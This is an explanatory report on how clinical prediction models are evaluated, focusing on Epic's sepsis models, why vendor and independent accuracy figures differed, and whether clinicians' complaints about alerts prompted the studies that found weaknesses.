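# Clinical prediction models that clinicians rightly distrusted, and what they show about human review

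## What is a clinical prediction model, and what would show that distrust of it was right?

A clinical prediction model is software that turns a patient's data into a risk score for a condition or event, such as a heart attack within ten years or death during a hospital stay. Some use formulas that a doctor could work out on paper, while others use machine learning to combine dozens of measurements from the patient's record. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but that very few models of any kind are in routine use.

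Clinicians (the doctors, nurses and other professionals who treat patients) distrusted some of the few models that hospitals did adopt. The best-known cases are the Epic Sepsis Model, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found to predict sepsis poorly, and Watson for Oncology, an IBM tool that recommended cancer treatments. It is hard to judge whether the distrust was right, because a model can seem excellent by one measure and poor by another on the same patients, and a clinician can be right about a bad tool for reasons that would apply equally to a good one.

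### How a score becomes an alert

Hospital alerts for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, have drawn more argument than alerts for any other condition. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second version of Epic's sepsis model runs. Every 15 minutes, the software takes 66 features from each patient's record and computes a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Each health system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluation. A hospital can also run the model in silent mode, where nobody on the ward sees the scores, and can mute further alerts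 about a patient for some hours after one fires.

An alert can go to a rapid response team instead of the doctor or nurse at the bedside. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, another Epic model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts the team when a patient reaches the highest risk band, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*.

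Most hospitals that use such models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds charts, orders and test results. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which about half of US hospitals took part. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive models working inside the record, and 80% of those hospitals had at least some from the record's developer. Among hospitals with the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of the rest. *Bending the patient safety curve* attributes the spread of one vendor's sepsis model to convenience. Academics had published over 1,800 studies of sepsis prediction programs, but hospitals had not widely adopted any of those programs. The vendor's model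 had no published critical evaluation, but it came in a package that hundreds of hospitals already had.

Some makers seek regulatory clearance. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026. Even for this tool, the figure of nearly 20% fewer deaths came from the university that developed it.

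### The measures, in one invented example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 70 have the condition that a model is supposed to find. At the alert threshold the hospital has set, the results are as follows.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 93 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 837 | 865 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 42 of 70, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 837 of 930, or 90%. Calculating either figure requires knowing which patients have the condition, and a clinician who has just received an alert doesn't know that yet. The clinician wants the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, which here is 42 of 135, or 31%. More than two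 in three alerts are false alarms, and 28 patients with the condition trigger no alert.

At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same model, unchanged, would flag 12 of the 20 and 98 of the 980 others. Its PPV would fall to 12 in 110, or about 11%.

Makers and researchers most often quote a measure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.86, which most readers would consider strong. It has the same AUROC in the second hospital, where eight or nine alerts in ten are false, because the AUROC compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, as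 if the two were equally common. Even the first ward has 13 healthy patients for every sick one, so the 10% of healthy patients who are flagged outnumber the 60% of sick patients who are.

Results from real hospitals are close to the invented figures. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model in silent mode on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, it had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6%, an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model at four health systems, after each had tuned it to its own past patients. The model's AUROC was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). But with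 the threshold set for 60% sensitivity, its PPV was lower in Cleveland (20%) than in Oregon (26%), where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The effect is more extreme for rarer conditions. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's sepsis model for children found 36% of the 189 cases among 166,943 emergency visits, with a PPV of 3%. Those numbers imply a specificity of nearly 99%.

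A model with a low PPV can still be useful, depending on what follows an alert. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations of that kind for each one that a patient needed. If surgeons can accept that ratio, a ward may well accept it for an alert that takes a nurse two minutes, though perhaps not if the nurse gets forty such alerts a shift. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value is enough to call a model useful, because the AUROC doesn't account for how much harm false positives and false negatives do.

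AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the condition. Suppose the predicted risks of the 1,000 invented patients add up to 140 cases, but only 70 occurred. The model overstates risk twofold, yet its AUROC could still be perfect, because halving every risk would not change how it ranks patients. ADNEX had a milder calibration error. In a test on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than it had predicted.

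All of these figures depend on the reference standard, the definition of the condition used to score the predictions. Suppose a panel of doctors reviews the 70 cases and decides that 20 of them, including 12 that the model had flagged, never had the condition. PPV drops from 31% to 22%. The choice of definition would matter little for a broken leg, but sepsis has no single decisive test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics and if a score of organ failure had risen by two points within a set period. They acknowledge that this definition agrees only imperfectly with doctors' reviews of the charts and that it misses septic patients whom nobody treated. A vendor that defines sepsis by billing codes will get different results from the same model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than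 claimed* quotes one of the researchers in the 2021 study as saying that Epic was not wrong in its analysis and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

The count also depends on whether one scores patients or predictions. Evaluators usually take one score for each patient, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the whole stay. But clinicians receive alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues scored the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and PPV from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They think the usual method makes models look better than they are. Their own method has weaknesses too, since the result depends on the length of the window. A nurse who says the alerts are nearly always wrong and a vendor who cites an AUROC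 of 0.86 may therefore both be describing the same model accurately.

### Why a maker's figures and a hospital's can differ

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as those it was built on. External validation tests it on patients from another place, period or setting, and ideally people who did not build the model do the testing. In local validation, a hospital tests a model on its own patients.

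The simplest source of disagreement is overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data along with real patterns. Collins and colleagues show this with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise, using samples of different sizes, and tested each model on the patients it had learned from. The AUROC was 0.815 in the full dataset, but in small samples the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Proper internal validation corrects for much of this, but it cannot show how a model will perform on different kinds of patients. In the four-system study, Epic's second model did worse at the two specialist referral centres, whose patients stayed longer and developed sepsis later, than at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at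 Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have overwhelmed staff with alerts or missed many patients.

Outside tests of Epic's models have mostly found lower performance than the company reported. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 external validations, covering 2.3 million patients, in which the average AUROC was consistently lower than Epic's own figure. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models, and results for its second sepsis model partly support that reply. Epic's internal AUROC for that model was 0.83 to 0.86, and four outside health systems got 0.82 to 0.92. However, the outside researchers got Epic's figure from its staff in a Microsoft Teams meeting, which suggests that a hospital could have checked little for itself.

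Local validation is the obvious remedy, and many hospitals report doing it. Chang and colleagues found that 71% of hospitals using predictive models in the 2024 survey reported evaluating all or most of them for accuracy. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the share at 66% from the same survey. These self-reported figures don't show how good the evaluations were or what they found. Collins and colleagues object to the word "validated" itself, because people take it as approval when it may mean only that somebody tested the model.

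### When distrust counts as justified

Suppose the clinicians on the invented ward dislike the model, and an outside team later publishes poor results for it. How far we can say the clinicians knew the model performed poorly depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Were the doubts on record before the test? A dated email, an incident report, committee minutes or an earlier survey will do. Recollections count for much less, because anyone who has read that a model failed can remember having suspected it.
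2. Did an independent test find a weakness? The maker should not have run it, and preferably the doubters should not have either. "Weakness" also needs a yardstick: the maker's claims, a rival method, or the decision that the alert is meant to inform. A PPV of 31% might be a scandal or a bargain.
3. Was it the weakness that the clinicians had doubted? Say that a nurse complains in March that most alerts are false, and in September the team reports that the model misses 28 patients in 70. Both statements are true of the invented model. The nurse still did not foresee the team's finding.
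4. Did the doubts cause the test? The team may have been following up the nurse's complaint, or it may have been working its way through every widely used model without having heard of her.

Clinicians' distrust of a model was justified if it was on record before the model was tested and concerned the weakness the test then found. Whether the distrust also led to the test is a separate question, and probably the more important one for human review, because a hospital that relies on its clinicians to detect a faulty model has to follow up on their doubts.

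Matching a clinician's doubt to a model's weakness is hard because many clinicians dislike alerts or computers in general, and a complaint about one tool may express no more than that. Wong and colleagues note that all sepsis prediction models, including the good ones, produce a heavy burden of alerts, so "too many alerts" is weak evidence of insight into a particular model. "It fires after I have already ordered the antibiotics" is much better evidence, since it names a fault that another model might not have. Another test is whether the same person would distrust a sounder tool less. All four health systems in the 2026 study replaced Epic's first sepsis model with its second and changed nothing else in the workflow. At 60% sensitivity, PPV rose from between 7% and 14% to between 13% and 26%. Distrust of the first model in particular should have eased after the switch, while a general dislike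 of alerts should have stayed about the same. The researchers measured the scores but not the staff's opinions of them.

Well-known cases of justified distrust can't show how often distrust is right, however carefully each case is studied, because they became well known when the doubters turned out to be right. Imagine a hospital with 20 tools, 5 of them faulty, whose clinicians complain about all 20. Anyone who studies only the 5 failures will find a complaint before each one and may conclude that clinicians are good at spotting bad software, even though the complaints didn't distinguish the faulty tools from the 15 that worked. Distrust can be assessed like an alert, by its sensitivity (here every faulty tool drew a complaint) and its PPV (only a quarter of the complaints were about faulty tools). Neither can be calculated from a collection of well-known failures, because it omits most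 of the tools that failed without anyone doubting them and nearly all of those that clinicians doubted but that worked. At RWJBarnabas, for example, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with the Epic model that calls the rapid response team. If nurses there complained about the model in its first month, nobody has had much reason to record it.

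## How did the Epic Sepsis Model fail, and why did the vendor's figures look better?

Epic Systems supplies the electronic health record to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of the patient's data. A penalty during training keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

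Hospitals had little evidence about the model beyond the vendor's own figures. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the researchers who tested the model that year as saying that the evidence consisted largely of confidential vendor documents that had never been peer reviewed.

### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study by University of Michigan researchers, compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a patient as septic if the case met either of two definitions. The first was the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the second required a diagnosis code for sepsis plus signs of inflammation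 and organ dysfunction measured within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor as well.

Michigan's operations committee had set the alert threshold at 6. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The score reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. These included 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, so the model missed 1,709. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases with a PPV of 7%, so the model did a little less than twice as well as random selection.

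Even 843 is too high a count of the patients the model could have helped. The study excluded hospitalizations in which staff could have received the model's alerts, so the clinicians who gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 did so without its help. That leaves 183 patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, whom the model flagged and whose antibiotics came late. To reach those 183, staff would have had to check 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one.

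### Why Epic's own test gave a higher figure

Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the Michigan study, gave Medical Xpress (2021) two reasons for the gap. Both concern how Epic decided which patients had sepsis and when it began.

Epic counted patients as septic if hospitals had billed for sepsis. Singh objected that billing practice varies between hospitals, and between services within a hospital, so billing codes alone are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Coders also work from what clinicians wrote in the chart, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who would have benefited most from a warning, often have no code for it. If the model gives such a patient a low score, a test based on measured organ dysfunction counts that as a miss, but a test based on codes does not.

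Some outside evidence fits this account. Cull and colleagues tested version 1 in 2023, identifying sepsis by diagnosis code, and got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Cull's patients came from a different hospital, so the definition may not fully explain the result. Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition better, though they tested the model's second version. They scored the same predictions for the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

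Singh's other reason was that Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the moment when the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had therefore trained the model to recognise patients whom somebody was about to treat. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) describes the general fault as incorporation bias, which occurs when the information used to make a prediction also helps to determine the outcome. If an antibiotic order can both mark the start of sepsis and raise the score, a model will look good on past records and do worse on a ward.

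In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders blood cultures, antibiotics and a blood lactate test. At 10:15 the software recalculates the patient's score, and the antibiotic order pushes it over the threshold for an alert. At 10:55 the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. Evaluators who compare the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met would count this as a success with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert appeared.

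The timing in that example is realistic. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. When clinicians ordered antibiotics for a septic patient, they did so a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria. In 85% of the septic hospitalizations, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, cultures or a lactate measurement before that point. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time including scores only up to a different point in the hospitalization.

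| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggested clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row's impressive figures include patients who already had sepsis when the model "predicted" it. The second row uses the usual method, and its AUROC is close to the 0.63 reported in the 2021 study. Both figures somewhat overstate the model's performance because they include scores from after treatment had begun. In the third row, the model does no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% is what a hospital would get by picking patients at random, and its AUROC of just under 0.5 means that patients who later developed sepsis had, if anything, scored slightly lower than the rest.

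The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers stopped counting at the order for blood cultures, and only slightly, to 0.61, when they stopped at the order for fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this is the pattern to expect if the score rose mainly in response to their suspicions. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the researchers said they suspected this was happening.

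Some of the fall, however, occurred because any model has less information early in a stay. At the first sign of treatment, the median septic patient had 22 orders on record, against 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues checked how much this mattered by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Reliance on clinicians' orders therefore probably explains the difference between the two drops better than it explains the whole 0.15. The comparison model's failure also suggests that predicting sepsis before any clinician suspected it was very hard for any model with the data available.

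A missing order can also mislead a model by making a patient look healthier. Prasad and colleagues describe a sepsis model by other developers that filled in an impossibly low value of −9,999 wherever a lactate result was missing. The model treated a patient as extremely healthy on that measure when no doctor had been worried enough to order the test. A doctor reassured by the low score might then put off the test for longer. Prasad and colleagues call this an awareness deadlock and present it as a theoretical risk. They did not examine whether Epic's model behaves this way.

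Outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap each cause explains, because Epic has not named the three health systems that supplied its data and nobody else can repeat its test. Effects measured elsewhere give some idea. Changing the definition of sepsis changed the second version's AUROC by up to 0.09. Switching from the usual method of choosing which scores to count to the most lenient one changed the first version's AUROC by 0.25. Epic's range was 0.13 to 0.20 above the Michigan figure, a gap that the timing of the scores counted could explain by itself but the definition probably could not. Tests elsewhere showed that the choice of hospital also matters.

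### Epic's reply

Epic defended the model in a statement, saying that a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the formula and its inputs were available to administrators at the hospitals that used the model.

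Raising the threshold does reduce the number of alerts, and a larger share of them will usually be right. But the model will also miss more patients, and at a threshold of 6 it was already missing two in three. A new threshold also wouldn't change the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Researchers tested higher thresholds at five hospitals in another health system. TechTarget reports that with the threshold between 8 and 10, Epic's score had better specificity and balanced accuracy than older bedside scores, such as the organ-failure score SOFA and SIRS, a checklist of signs that includes fever and a fast pulse. But it missed a larger share of true cases and gave its warnings later than SIRS or SOFA did.

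Opening the formula to customers answers the complaint that nobody could see how the model worked, but the researchers also objected that Epic had published no evidence of how well it worked. An administrator can learn from the list of weights that antibiotic orders raise the score, but would need a study of the hospital's own patients to learn how often the score rises too late.

### Tests at other hospitals

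Michigan is a referral centre with many complicated patients, which may partly explain the model's poor performance there. There is good evidence that the model does worse in such places. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one network in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023). The model performed worse at the hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers thought that sepsis might be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, and that such models might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

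The 2026 study of four health systems supports them. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently alongside its successor, scored both against the same definition of sepsis, and found that version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. On that evidence, Michigan's 0.63 was near the bottom of what hospitals could expect from version 1, and some hospitals could achieve Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. A hospital could not tell from the information sheet whether its own result would be closer to Michigan's or to Epic's.

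An emergency department ought to suit the model better than a specialist ward, since most patients there do not have sepsis and are not especially ill. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 on 145,885 visits in 2023 to the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston. The alert fired in 4.9% of visits. Over the whole hospital stay, it flagged 41.5% of the patients who had sepsis, with a PPV of 31%, which is far better than chance when sepsis affects fewer than 4% of patients. When the researchers counted only alerts in the six hours before sepsis began, sensitivity fell to 14.7% and PPV to 7.6%. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

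The Houston figures are rough. To get 14.7%, the researchers divided the 550 timely alerts by 3,730 patients, leaving out 1,703 others who had sepsis but whose alerts fell outside the six-hour window. Including those patients lowers sensitivity to 10%. The comparison with randomly timed alerts is also hard to follow, since an alert that fires at random on about 4.5% of visits should catch about 4.5% of cases, but the researchers report 1.3%. The median of zero minutes may partly reflect how the hospitals had set up the alert. It appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart after the score had crossed the threshold, so a nurse who opened the chart an hour after that saw the warning an hour late. That delay matters as much to the patient as any other, but the formula didn't cause it.

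Ostermayer and colleagues also attribute part of the model's poor performance to differences in how sepsis was defined. But they write that Epic had classified sepsis by lactic acid values, while Singh says it used billing codes. The discrepancy is another sign that outsiders had difficulty establishing what the original test had measured.

Hospitals wanted earlier treatment and fewer deaths, and accuracy is only a stand-in for those. The evidence on whether the model achieved them is thin and mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert built on the model. Dutta and colleagues doubt that result. It came from a before-and-after comparison that used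 billing codes to identify sepsis, and during a campaign against sepsis a hospital tends to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better.

### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic dropped the definition of sepsis that critics had attacked and trained the new model on Sepsis-3, the most common definition in clinical research, which requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Epic also let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. The inputs still include medicines that staff have given.

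For version 2, Epic's figures and the outside figures agree. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. They retrained the model on about 250,000 local encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and ran it silently for nearly six months. It had a PPV of 20% and an AUROC of 0.89, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 from the four health systems. The gap closed once Epic and the hospitals used the same definition of sepsis, which is decent evidence that the earlier definition had helped cause it, although the local retraining would have narrowed it anyway.

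The new range is mostly not comparable with Michigan's 0.63, because the 2021 study covered hospitalized patients, while the newer studies also count people who visited the emergency department and went home. Many of those people have minor problems, such as a sprained wrist, and are easy to score as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, visits that ended with the patient going home made up 68% of encounters. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to the hospital, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters.

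The fairest comparison tests both versions on the same patients, and version 2 did better at all four health systems and at every threshold. At 60% sensitivity its PPV was nearly double that of version 1, so a hospital that switches can expect roughly half as many false alerts for the same number of cases caught. The comparison may slightly overstate version 2's advantage, because its alerts were live while version 1 ran in the background. When an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can help the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant change. The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and in the Boston area, where no alert could have influenced care, produced similar AUROCs.

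Version 2 gives erratic scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If those patients are counted as missed, as they were from the ward staff's point of view, a stated sensitivity of 60% falls to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

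Version 2 seems to offer some warning before clinicians act, where version 1 offered none, but how much is still uncertain. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and when the model did flag a case in advance, the median warning was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. Version 1 did not keep its accuracy under this kind of restriction. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no loss for version 2 when they stopped at cultures or antibiotics and used the Sepsis-3 definition, but when they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. They give this drop only one sentence, but it deserves more attention because lactate was the first order in nearly half of the septic hospitalizations in Kamran and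 colleagues' data. Part of the drop may come from a change in the patients compared. A related measure, which tends to rise as the condition becomes more common, went up at the same time, which suggests that the remaining patients were a sicker group.

All of these results use one score per patient. In the earlier Boston example, version 2's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction separately. They trace the difference mainly to how the usual method picks each patient's score. It ignores any false alarms that a septic patient set off more than eight hours before onset. The short stays of patients who never develop sepsis also raise the AUROC under this method, because they leave few chances for a false alarm. Their median stay was under five hours, against nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

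Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62 is low even compared with other tests that score each prediction. Over a similar window, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84, and the four health systems got 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve hours. This may be because Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic ships, without local retraining, and calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being far more common in the first hours than later. Even at the four health systems, where the figures were higher, staff would have had to look into between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who became septic in the next four hours.

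Hospitals usually handle this many alerts by muting repeats, but muting can worsen the model's performance. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think patients developing sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the alert during the hours when it would have been right. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting because it reduces the number of alerts, but they concede that it can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

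### Which version hospitals use

Hospitals kept using version 1 after the Michigan results were published in 2021. Houston's public hospital system switched it on in December 2022, eighteen months after publication and a few weeks after Epic released version 2. In May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 health care organizations were running version 1 and 78 version 2. By August 2025, version 2 had reached 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

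None of the published tests explains why so many stayed. Switching takes work. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match each of the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and retrain the model before they could begin to test it. Hospitals also come to rely on an alert once it is in place. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side, which would have been the cleanest comparison, because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

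## What did nurses and doctors notice about the sepsis alerts, and did it lead to the discovery?

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses had reported too many of them. Fourteen months later, Michigan researchers published the study that found the model predicted sepsis poorly. The dates and the researchers' own accounts give little support to the idea that nurses noticed a bad model and researchers then proved them right.

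### The order of events at Michigan

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2018 to 20 October 2019 | Period covered by the validation study |
| Spring 2020 | Nurses report a large rise in sepsis alerts |
| April 2020 | The hospital pauses the alerts |
| June 2021 | The validation study appears |
| July 2021 | A letter in a medical journal blames the pandemic for false alerts |
| November 2021 | A count of alerts at 24 hospitals appears |

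The validation period, whose exact dates come from Healthcare IT News, ended about six months before the pause, so nothing the nurses saw during the pandemic could have affected the results. Their reports could still have prompted the study, since researchers who began after April 2020 would have had good reason to choose patients from before covid.

The motive is known only second-hand, from Healthcare Innovation's summary of a report in Wired. The University of Michigan's health system had asked Karandeep Singh to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning, and he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. Michigan had a licence for Epic's sepsis model, which no independent group had tested. The summary does not mention nurses.

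Singh credited nurses with prompting a different study, the count of alerts. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), he described their reports of a large rise as the "primary motivation" for looking at the scores from that period. If nurses had prompted the validation too, he would probably have said so somewhere, though a short summary might have left them out. Two of the validation's authors were registered nurses, according to the University of Michigan's announcement, so nurses had a part in it, but that doesn't tell us whose idea it was.

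Some of Michigan's staff were probably receiving alerts before the pandemic, because the validation excluded hospitalizations in which staff could have received them. The researchers mention no complaints from that period.

### Whether there really were more alerts

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of the first covid case and counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day. The count covered alerts the model would have produced at that setting, whether or not staff saw them, so it could continue at Michigan after the pause.

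Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals had a combined average of 10,159 patients a day, of whom 953, or 9%, would have set off an alert. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but the number who would have set off an alert had risen by 43% to 1,363, or 21% of patients. A nurse looking after five typical patients would have gone from one alert every other day to one a day. Two weeks later, 1,504 patients a day would have set off an alert. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. The pause at Michigan coincided with the rise.

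Part of the increase occurred because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with fewer of the patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. In the week after the first case, the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients than in the week before, but the number of alerts hardly changed.

The fall in patient numbers can't account for the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, spreading the original 953 daily alerts over the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rise to 21% required another 410 alerts a day from patients who had newly arrived or had got worse. Judging the model depends on whether those 410 alerts were right.

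### False alerts or sicker patients

In the July letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts at Michigan "spurious" and blame dataset shift, a change in patients, practice or technology that makes a model's training data unrepresentative of current use. Epic had fitted the model to patients from 2013 to 2015, when fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of covid. A formula with fixed weights would treat the two fevers alike and give many covid patients a high score for a bacterial illness they did not have.

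Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious. They write that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain why a larger share of patients had alerts, and that the rise in total alerts shows how much extra work covid created. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went on to need intensive care or died. With more patients in danger, the model may have been working as intended when it flagged more of them.

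If the alerts were spurious, PPV should have fallen in the spring of 2020, whereas it should have held steady or risen if patients were simply sicker. The alert count did not measure accuracy, and the letter includes no figures on it, so nobody has shown which was the larger cause. Singh, an author of both papers, was giving both explanations by November and mentioned dataset shift only as a possibility.

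Both could be true. In the nine-hospital comparison that Michigan Medicine described, the model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, and the first wave of covid may have made every large hospital more like them. The answer also depends on what counts as sepsis. Fierce Healthcare points out that viruses, including the one that causes covid, can also cause sepsis. An alert about a patient with viral sepsis could be correct under a definition based on organ failure but still be of little use, because hospitals had mostly planned their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

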